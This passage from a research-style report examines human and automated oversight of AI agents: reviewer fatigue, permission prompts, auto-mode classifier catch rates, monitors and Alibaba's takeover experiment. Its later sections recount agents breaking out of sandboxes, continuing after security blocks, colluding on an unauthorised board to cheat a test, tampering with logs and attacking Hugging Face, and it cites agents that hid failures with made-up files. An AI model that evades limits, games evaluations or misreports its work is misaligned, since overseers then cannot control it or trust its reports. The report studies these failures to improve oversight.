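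*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead accepts an agent whose goal is to be shut down. Such an agent presses its off switch if it gains access to it, so an agent that escapes human control stops instead of doing harm. The paper argues that the danger of such agents manipulating people into shutting them down is not so serious. Easy access to the switch removes the reason to provoke people, but an agent that presses it immediately does no work.

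### Reviewers who tire

The review condition treats the catch rate as fixed, but reviewing one action can make a person less careful with the next. Suppose ten of 100 actions are bad, and software can pick out 50 that include nine of the bad ones. If a person catches 90% of the bad actions they see when reviewing 50 but only 60% when reviewing 100, they stop about eight by reviewing half and six by reviewing everything. This advantage depends on the software's sorting, because a random half would contain five bad actions on average, of which the person would stop only 4.5.

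Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this problem for AI agents, systems built on language models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a command line. Turan labelled 125 possible actions by a coding agent, mostly hard cases, and judged that 83 of them needed a person's approval or should never happen. A guard program gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability after *n* reviews was

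*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first *C* reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. Turan varied the threshold to find what share of actions the reviewer should check so that the fewest dangerous ones get through.

| Reviews before fatigue (*C*) | Best share to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when reviewing everything |
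|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Missed actions include those the guard let through and those the tired reviewer approved. When Turan assumed that review was reliable and assigned penalties to misses and false alarms, the policy with the lowest total penalty for the same guard was to send almost everything to a person.

The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. Nobody fitted the curve to real reviewers, and it generously assumes that they make no mistakes at first, though rested people make mistakes too. The percentages also depend on one person's labels for a small, deliberately difficult set of actions. When Turan had a language model label the actions as three different reviewers, it called 87 of them safe as a pragmatic reviewer and only 45 as a cautious one. A reviewer's catch rate therefore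 depends partly on who defines which actions are dangerous.

Turan credits the main ideas to earlier work. FALCON models experts who tire as they take on more cases, while DeCCaF gives each expert a fixed error rate and a limited workload. In both, attention is scarce, so it has a shadow price, which is the harm that one more careful review would prevent elsewhere. A review is worthwhile only if its net benefit exceeds that harm. Reviewing a harmless action can fail this test even when the reviewer is otherwise idle, because it leaves them more tired for a dangerous one later.

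A related model, from Banik and Hovakimyan's (2026) *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, covers people who supervise a robot and may not step in when they should. It assumes that an attempted takeover carries a penalty *h* for effort and disruption and succeeds with probability *q*. An attempt is worthwhile only if the benefit of human control would exceed *h*/*q*. If *h* is 10, the benefit must exceed about 11 for an alert supervisor with a *q* of 0.9, but 50 for an inattentive one with a *q* of 0.2. When the task was to hold a drone at a set altitude, switching control by this rule led to a lower penalty than leaving either the person or the software in charge throughout. Banik and Hovakimyan assumed the value of *q* and left calibrating it against real operators to future work.

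## Approving an AI agent's actions one at a time

Turan had to assume how quickly a person tires of reviewing an AI agent's actions. Anthropic has since published measurements from Claude Code, its agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. One wrong command can delete files or send passwords to a stranger. Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files, so some users had to decide dozens or even hundreds of times a day whether to override it.

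### Four controls in a coding agent

The language model in a coding agent cannot open files or run commands itself. It proposes an action, and a program called the harness carries it out and returns the result. The model then proposes its next action, and a long session can include hundreds of them. Four kinds of control can stop an action.

| Control | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Whoever sets it up, before work starts | Commands can change files only in the project folder and cannot reach the internet |
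| Standing rule | The user or the maker, in advance | Always allow the test program, never allow deletion |
| Approval prompt | The user, just before the action | "Allow this command?" |
| Automatic review | A second model, just before the action | Block an upload of private code to a public site |

A sandbox enforces limits on what an agent can do, whatever the model proposes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes how Claude Code's sandbox isolates commands from the network and from most of the computer's files. But real work often needs the network or files elsewhere, and a sandbox does not protect the files inside it, so an agent confined to a project folder can still delete the project. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents. Three made the sandbox optional, two offered to rerun a failed command outside it, and one had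 no sandbox.

Standing rules usually match the text of a command, which is a poor guide to what the command does. For example, an agent that is blocked from using the standard delete command can still delete a file with a line of Python, and a rule that allows every Python program lets the agent do almost anything.

### How automatic review decides

Anthropic calls its automatic review auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the harness first lets through actions that cannot change anything, such as file searches, and actions that the user's narrower rules allow. It also lets through edits inside the project, because users can check those afterwards in version history. A second model, called a classifier, allows or blocks every other action.

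The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about it at more length. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

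The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent therefore cannot persuade it to approve an action, and instructions that an attacker hides in a web page do not reach it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

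When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness prompts the user. New sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode since August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode is the built-in default on every plan from version 2.1.283.

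### What users did with the prompts

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for upcoming work, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users started a quarter of interactive sessions with the prompts bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point done this or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs.

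Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading, but the rate alone cannot show this. If one action in 1,000 were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, and these users would have refused too many. The comparison with plans gives Anthropic's reading some support, but people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different design. The bypassed sessions are better evidence that prompts were failing as a safeguard, because nobody was reviewing individual actions in those sessions.

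### One dangerous command

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

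The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
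| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A person added little to automatic review here. Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Some commands were evidently hard for both to catch, because if the two had erred independently, testers would have caught about 16 of auto mode's 116 misses instead of six.

How a designer combines the two reviewers matters much more. If either can block a command, they stop 943. If the person can overrule the classifier and behaves as these testers did, they stop only 137. A warning from the classifier would probably make people more careful than the testers were, but if every automatic block led to an approval prompt, people could still approve many of the commands the classifier had blocked.

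The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, the loss of attention after many similar requests. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start. Fatigue also cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Turan's simulated reviewers did far better than these testers.

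### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers knew they were in a study and worked in an artificial codebase, so they had no files of their own to lose. Some may have assumed that nothing they approved could do real damage. A developer responsible for a company's database might check commands more carefully, though someone who has already approved thousands of harmless ones at work might pay less attention.

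Each tester's result is also based on only one planted command, which Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. Real mistakes are often subtler, as the 17% miss rate on the 52 real cases suggests. The score counts only whether the dangerous command was blocked, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or auto mode blocked harmless commands in the study.

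Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those with riskier work may have preferred to approve actions manually. The comparison also excludes sessions that the safety systems did not flag.

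Outside firms ran further tests for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions, and none succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with all permission checks off, only 0.09% of such attacks succeeded, so the models provided nearly all of that protection.

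The software developer Simon Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constant approval prompts. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he still points to the 11% of commands it missed and asks for more independent confirmation. In his example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a second package, which then steals the user's data. He doubts any version of auto mode could stop this, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

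### What these catch rates are worth

The review condition from the off-switch game shows when a catch rate of 13.6% is worth having. Review beats letting the agent act unchecked when

*L*/*G* > *p*(1 − *a*) / ((1 − *p*)*c*),

where *L* is again the loss from a bad action, *G* the gain from a good one, *p* the share of good actions, *a* the share of those the reviewer approves and *c* the catch rate. Suppose one action in 1,000 is bad. If bad actions are that rare, nearly all refusals must be of good ones, so we can take *a* as 0.97 from the approval rate in real use. With the testers' catch rate,

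0.999 × 0.03 / (0.001 × 0.136) ≈ 220.

Approval prompts are therefore worth using only if a bad action does at least about 220 times as much harm as blocking a good one. The table shows how this threshold changes with the catch rate.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | A bad action must cost at least |
|---|---|---|
| Tester, early in a session | 17% | about 176 times a blocked good one |
| Tester, average | 13.6% | about 220 times |
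| Tester, after 50 prompts | 5% | about 600 times |
| Automatic review, same *a* | 89% | about 34 times |

The last row keeps *a* at 0.97 so that only the catch rate differs. If auto mode wrongly blocks only 0.4% of good actions, as it did on the staff's real work, its threshold falls to about 4.5 times.

A threshold of 220 is lower than it sounds, because blocking a good action often costs very little. If it wastes 50p of a developer's time, requiring approval breaks even when a bad action costs £110, which is less than the cost of a lost day's work. Reading the prompts costs more. At five seconds each and £30 an hour, 1,000 prompts take about £42 of the developer's time, which raises the threshold to about £417. A developer who clicks without reading saves most of that money but catches fewer bad actions.

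Even with the average tester watching, an agent does more harm than good if the harm from a bad action is more than about 1,120 times the benefit of a good one. With a catch rate of 89%, this limit is about 8,800 times. These figures depend heavily on the assumed share of bad actions. If one action in 100 were bad, approval prompts would become worthwhile at about 22 times instead of 220.

### Damage that a prompt does not reveal

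Even a careful reader can approve a harmful command if the approval prompt does not show what the command will do. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that misused files or could have done so. Some agents wiped whole drives or leaked passwords. Of the reports that showed whether the user could recover from the harm, 40% described permanent loss.

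Problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the agent was acting without approval prompts, typically because the user had switched them off. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, and a few reports involved both problems. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves everything in that file. Public reports can show how review fails, but they aren't a representative sample for estimating how often it fails, because people complain when they lose their files and rarely write about a bad command they refused.

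Automatic reviewers that read only the command have the same blind spot. The command "make clean && make" normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. But a separate file determines what it deletes, so in a sabotaged project it could delete the source code. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. They paired each task with one that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. Under auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

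Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox, records what it changed, and shows the changes to a reviewing model. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Stricter review could not have achieved the same result, because without the record of changes, Caper's reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, compared with 1.0% with it.

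Some caution is needed because the researchers wrote the dangerous tasks themselves and ran auto mode with another company's model as the classifier. Caper also has to cut off the network during the trial run, because nobody can take back a password once it has left the computer. Still, the twins are strong evidence that a reviewer needs to see a command's effects, and this should apply to people as well as models.

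Auto mode also has a gap by design, since edits inside the project never reach the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with 128 requests whose goal was clear but whose permitted scope or risk was not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of those it should have blocked, largely because they were edits inside the project. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, so this figure does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary work. But it does show that the classifier's catch rate can be much higher than the whole system's.

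### What developers say about their own reviewing

Developers describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's testers were, though many admit to lapses. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

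Most also said they save their attention for the requests that matter, and 76.6% said they check more closely when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges. A 97% approval rate would not be a concern if people did this reliably, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw. Real developers are a different group and may do better with their own files, but their reports of their own vigilance are weak evidence that they do.

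Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the developer may only be tired or facing a deadline. A tool that learned from such approvals would apply them to later decisions. Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's agent Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

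Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not seem to review its actions more closely than other developers do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

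Developers who knew about the risks did not review actions more closely either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear of and how many actions they approve. The survey cannot show causation, but it gives another reason to doubt that awareness of automation bias alone will make people review more carefully.

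### Standing rules that mostly said "ask"

People who tire of approval prompts could decide their answers in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of email, travel and purchases. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks, such as by buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

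One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let eight actions through and sent the other ten to the participant. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automatic review | Own standing rules |
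|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action, with an uncertainty range of 8.1 to 32.1 points. They blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules did not clearly save time compared with requiring approval for every action, at least in a session this short.

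Most of the rules that participants wrote left the decision to the participants themselves. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and only 10 were "allow". Participants approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions that the "ask" rules referred to them. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

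A "never" rule for reading private information would have protected participants better without blocking any useful actions, because both actions in that category were overreach. Of the 35 participants, 23 chose "ask" and ten chose "never". Choosing "ask" was reasonable, because participants did not know what the assistant would propose and might have needed an exception. Yan suggests that tools could show people examples of the prompts an "ask" rule will produce, or propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one person.

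It is less clear why people with standing rules approved 67% of the overreach actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked about every action. Cautious people who chose "never" saw fewer prompts, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But this cannot explain the whole difference, because the rules group still blocked less overreach when the automatic blocks are included. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this. The groups may also have differed from the start, because the last batch of recruits was assigned only to the rules group.

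Automatic review in this experiment worked differently from Claude Code's auto mode. The model sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If it had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions. Participants in all three groups reported high control, so feeling in control was a poor guide to how much overreach they stopped.

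### Why these people refused so much more

Yan's participants blocked 60% of overreach when they had to approve each action, more than four times the catch rate of Anthropic's professional testers. Laypeople are unlikely to be better at supervising agents, but Yan's participants had more reason to keep looking for problems because they saw them more often. Seven of the 18 actions they reviewed were overreach, or one in every two or three prompts, while Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a whole session.

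The requests were also easier to understand. Anyone can judge whether they want an assistant to post publicly that they are travelling, but a shell command may be obscure even to a programmer. Participants had judged two examples in each category before the day began, which may have prompted them to think about permissions. Shorter sessions can explain only a little of the gap, since Anthropic's testers caught 17% even early on.

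The two studies also count different things as errors. A planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas some overreach was harmless or even welcome. Among participants asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Many of them probably decided they wanted the call, so their approval was a mistake only by the study's definition.

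Review is harder to justify when bad actions are rare, because there is less to catch, even if reviewers stay equally alert. Participants who reviewed actions one at a time let through 94.1% of the necessary ones. With seven bad actions in 18, their review is worthwhile under the review condition if an overreach action does more than about a sixth as much harm as blocking a useful one. With one bad action in 1,000 and the same skill, an overreach action would have to do more than about 99 times as much harm. Each error is probably also harder to notice when errors are rare.

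An experiment could separate the effects of rarity and readability by showing some people plain descriptions of an action's effects and others the raw command, and by varying how often a harmful action appears. An employer could run a similar test by planting harmful commands in its developers' ordinary work, as long as the harness never runs them. The employer should also count refusals of harmless commands, because Bainbridge warned that artificial failures cause distrust.

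## Supervising agents that run for hours

An AI agent that works alone for hours takes more actions than its supervisor can read. If an agent takes 300 actions an hour and a person needs five seconds to check each one, checking one agent would take 25 minutes of every hour, and checking three would take 75 minutes.

Even a supervisor who reads every action could miss the harm, because it may come from a sequence of steps that each look acceptable. For example, an agent preparing a report for a client might look up staff salaries in a database it has permission to use, copy them into a spreadsheet, save it in the project folder, and an hour later share the folder with the client. The supervisor would see the problem only if they remembered at that point that the folder contained the salaries. Once the client has opened the spreadsheet, nobody can undo the disclosure.

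Supervisors who cannot read every action usually rely on the agent's own account of its work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents hid failures by making up files or reporting unsupported results. A supervisor who read only the summary would have no sign of the failure.

### From approving actions to interrupting them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code while it still asked for approval by default. Long unattended runs were rare, and half of all turns (the stretches of work between one stop and the next) lasted less than about 45 seconds. But the longest turns grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

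People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic concludes that users keep overseeing the agent as they gain experience, but shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

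The figures fit that account, but they don't show that the watching is effective, because an interruption rate, like an override rate, doesn't measure how many mistakes people stopped. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and another 17% of interruptions came when it was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder read the same data less favourably, pointing out that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

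The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. This part of the study covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent would probably have used it less, so some of the difference between new and experienced users may reflect who kept using it.

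The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic counts this as a form of oversight, and it brings in a person who might not have been watching. But it depends on the agent recognising its own uncertainty, and as in the off-switch game, an agent that is confidently wrong has no incentive to ask.

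Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they did not. Oversight therefore seems least common on complex tasks, where mistakes may be hardest to notice.

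### Taking over from Alibaba's customer service agent

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba that tested what happens when people supervise an agent and take over if it fails. The experiment included 647 workers who answer customers' questions by text, usually in about three chats at a time. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an agent that handled some standardised problems, and they still handled all other chats themselves. The other 345 workers had no agent.

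Monitoring software followed the agent's chats and called in the worker when a problem was beyond the agent or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also take over before being called. Once they took over, they finished the chat.

Chats suitable for the agent became about 15% shorter, but customers' ratings of them fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. A daily analysis found no significant increase in customers contacting Alibaba again about the same problem, but an hourly one found an increase.

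The results varied with how the worker became involved. The table compares the agent's chats with similar ones that people handled from the start, with the paper's logarithmic estimates of chat length converted into percentages.

| Who took over, and why | Share of the agent's chats | Length of chat | Repeat contact within a week | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, after software flagged a technical problem | 44.1% | +21% | No significant change | No significant change |
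| Worker, after software flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker, before any flag | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody | 35.0% | −48% | No significant change | −0.86 |

Workers resolved the technical failures but needed some extra time. They did much worse with frustrated customers, whom the software usually flagged late in the chat. After taking over these chats, they sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with about ten in the other two groups, and showed less initiative in finding a solution. Wang and colleagues suggest learned helplessness as an explanation, meaning that people make less effort because they expect to fail. They conclude that intervening early matters more than whether the software or the worker starts it.

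That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The experiment randomized which workers had an agent, but not which customers became angry. The researchers matched chats on chat, customer and worker characteristics, but this cannot fully identify the customers who would have become angry with a human too. Some of the low ratings in the second row would probably have occurred anyway. The drop in effort was also modest, and workers' pay may have contributed to low effort in general, because they earned a quality bonus on chats that only people could handle but apparently not on those suitable for the agent.

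The last row shows the risk of relying on alerts. Neither the software nor the worker stepped in, yet ratings fell almost as much as for frustrated customers. The agent seems to have solved these problems about as often as people did, since repeat contacts did not change. Customers may have disliked its style, but a supervisor who waited for alerts would not have learned they were unhappy.

Supervising the agent helped workers with the chats it was not allowed to handle. Their ratings on those chats rose by 0.09 points, and they switched away to other chats less often. Across all chats, service became about 3% faster with no significant change in quality.

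Alibaba could instead assign supervision to specialists, who might notice trouble sooner. But specialists would deal mainly with customers the agent had already annoyed, and could become less familiar with ordinary cases. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, says such workers should have extra training, incentives and recognition. The experiment did not compare specialists with workers who do both jobs. It also tested an agent from 2024, and newer ones may fail less often or in different ways.

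### Limits that did not hold

Alibaba's supervisors could at least see the chats they were responsible for. In several 2026 incidents, AI companies relied on a technical limit to contain their agents and learned only later that it had failed.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, staff told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but it instead followed the benchmark's public rules, which said to post them on GitHub. OpenAI had assumed that a sandbox would prevent this. Earlier models gave up when they met such a barrier, but this one kept trying for about an hour and got through.

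OpenAI's staff could have stopped the session during that hour if they had known what the model was trying to do. They closed the public post quickly, but others had already read it, and six later record-setting entries to the benchmark cited it. The leak in this case was a useful research result, but nobody could have recalled a leaked password or a customer's medical file either.

In a second case, the same model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and continued after a security check blocked its first attempt. It described what it was doing in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. A reviewer who read those comments would have had a clear warning. Claude Code's automatic reviewer would miss such a warning because it does not see the agent's explanations. OpenAI paused internal access to the model because of incidents like these.

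A much larger failure followed in July, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with about 1,200 agents. OpenAI assumed that putting the agents in separate sandboxes would keep them apart, but they found a way to communicate on an unauthorised shared message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents worked out a general method of cheating on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to deceive the scoring system, partly by attempting to tamper with logs. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

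OpenAI could have halted the test at any time, but it did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the breach first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the safety organisation Redwood Research wrote the full report on the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their staff spent six days at OpenAI. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. One person spending ten seconds on each would need about 194 hours, or roughly five working weeks, to read them. The messages would have revealed the plan, but only software could have searched them in time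 to stop the attack.

Anthropic had a similar problem with its own tests. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The earliest evaluations took place in April, at least three months before the public learned of them. Staff had misconfigured the test environment that was assumed to confine the models.

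Anthropic's staff could have stopped those tests, but watching the agents more closely might not have helped. The agents' task was to attack computer systems, so a supervisor who believed the targets were artificial would have seen an attack succeed and recorded a good result. Someone needed to check which systems the agents' actions would reach, ideally before the test began.

### Approving plans and irreversible actions

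If people cannot check every action, they can save their attention for a few important decisions. For example, they can review the plan before the agent starts work. Claude Code's users rejected its plans far more often than its individual requests, and plans are shorter and easier to read than a long series of commands. But nobody has measured how many dangerous plans people catch.

An approved plan also limits an agent only if the agent keeps to it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. OpenAI's model had a clear instruction about where to post its results but posted them elsewhere. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped. A person or a program still has to compare what the agent does with the approved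 plan.

Another option is to require approval only for irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 1,200 actions in four hours would ask for approval about ten times.

Concentrating review on these actions could make it far more worthwhile. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is bad, and that half of the bad ones are irreversible. About one irreversible action in 16 would then be bad. If people caught 13.6% of those and refused 3% of the good ones, as in the earlier calculation, requiring approval would do more good than harm if a bad action did more than about 3.3 times as much harm as blocking a good one. The threshold for reviewing every action was about 220 times. People might also catch a larger share of the bad actions, because they would have fewer requests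 to read and more of those requests would be bad.

The other half of the bad actions would still go ahead without review, so this method works only if somebody finds and reverses them later. Mitchell and colleagues suggest batch review, in which the agent completes a unit of work and shows all the changes together. This suits code, where a developer can restore an earlier version.

It is also hard to know in advance which actions are irreversible. Anthropic's 0.8% is a model's estimate based on the context of single actions. OpenAI could delete the public post, but it could not make other people forget what they knew of it. In the salary example, saving a spreadsheet in a folder is easy to reverse until the agent shares the folder. A rule for single actions would need to flag the sharing, and the person approving it would need to know what was in the folder.

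### Monitoring the whole sequence

OpenAI responded to its incidents with a monitor that checks the sequence of the model's actions for signs that the model is evading a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards on a small set of recreated situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It did not report a catch rate or the number of false alarms. One of the misses was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop, and it had no effect only because it timed out. A fairer severity rating would consider what the command could have done, since a supervisor can't count on a timeout.

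OpenAI also reported no serious evasion of its safeguards since it restored limited access to the model several weeks earlier. It published that statement on 20 July, the day it found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Both accounts can be true, since the statement concerned the restored model and the agents in the cybersecurity test may not have had the same monitor, which works only where OpenAI has installed it.

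False alarms are a particular problem in long sessions, because the monitor has more chances to raise one. Suppose it checks an agent every ten minutes and wrongly pauses 0.5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one needless pause in an eight-hour run is

1 − 0.995⁴⁸ ≈ 21%.

If one such run in 200 goes wrong and the monitor always detects it, fewer than one in 40 of the runs it pauses will have a real problem. Users would soon learn that most pauses are false alarms and might resume the work without checking, which would recreate the approval fatigue the monitor was meant to avoid. OpenAI says that its first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions.

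The monitor also needs to act early. Alibaba's software usually detected frustration only after it had built up, and in July OpenAI's agents developed their method of cheating in only four hours. An alert that reaches a person the next morning can help an investigation but cannot prevent the harm. For fast or irreversible actions, the software has to stop the agent before consulting a person, as Bainbridge recommended for failures that unfold within seconds.

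### Whether supervising agents wears people out

All these methods assume that the person who receives the plan or the alert can still judge it well. Mitchell and colleagues doubt this. They apply Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Developers become less familiar with the code they review, and a beginner who always uses an agent may never learn enough to supervise one.

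Mitchell and colleagues also add a feedback loop to her argument. A tired supervisor approves a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim. The agent's developer treats the approval as a sign of success and trains the next version to produce more such plans. These are even easier to approve without thought, so supervision weakens further. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever a company trains its systems to win approval and assumes that people approve only good work.

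*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* has less evidence for its overall argument than its title suggests. It is a position paper that reports no experiment of its own, and it calls the feedback loop "potential". It cites a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, research on people who trust chatbots too much, and developers' own accounts of losing concentration. These make the decline plausible, but none of them measures how well the same people supervise agents after a year of doing so.

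Even people who keep their skills can supervise badly if they trust the agent too much. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a worker with limited capacity decides how much effort to put into each project. A better AI improves their joint results if the worker judges its ability correctly, but it can make them worse if the worker overrates it and withdraws too much effort.

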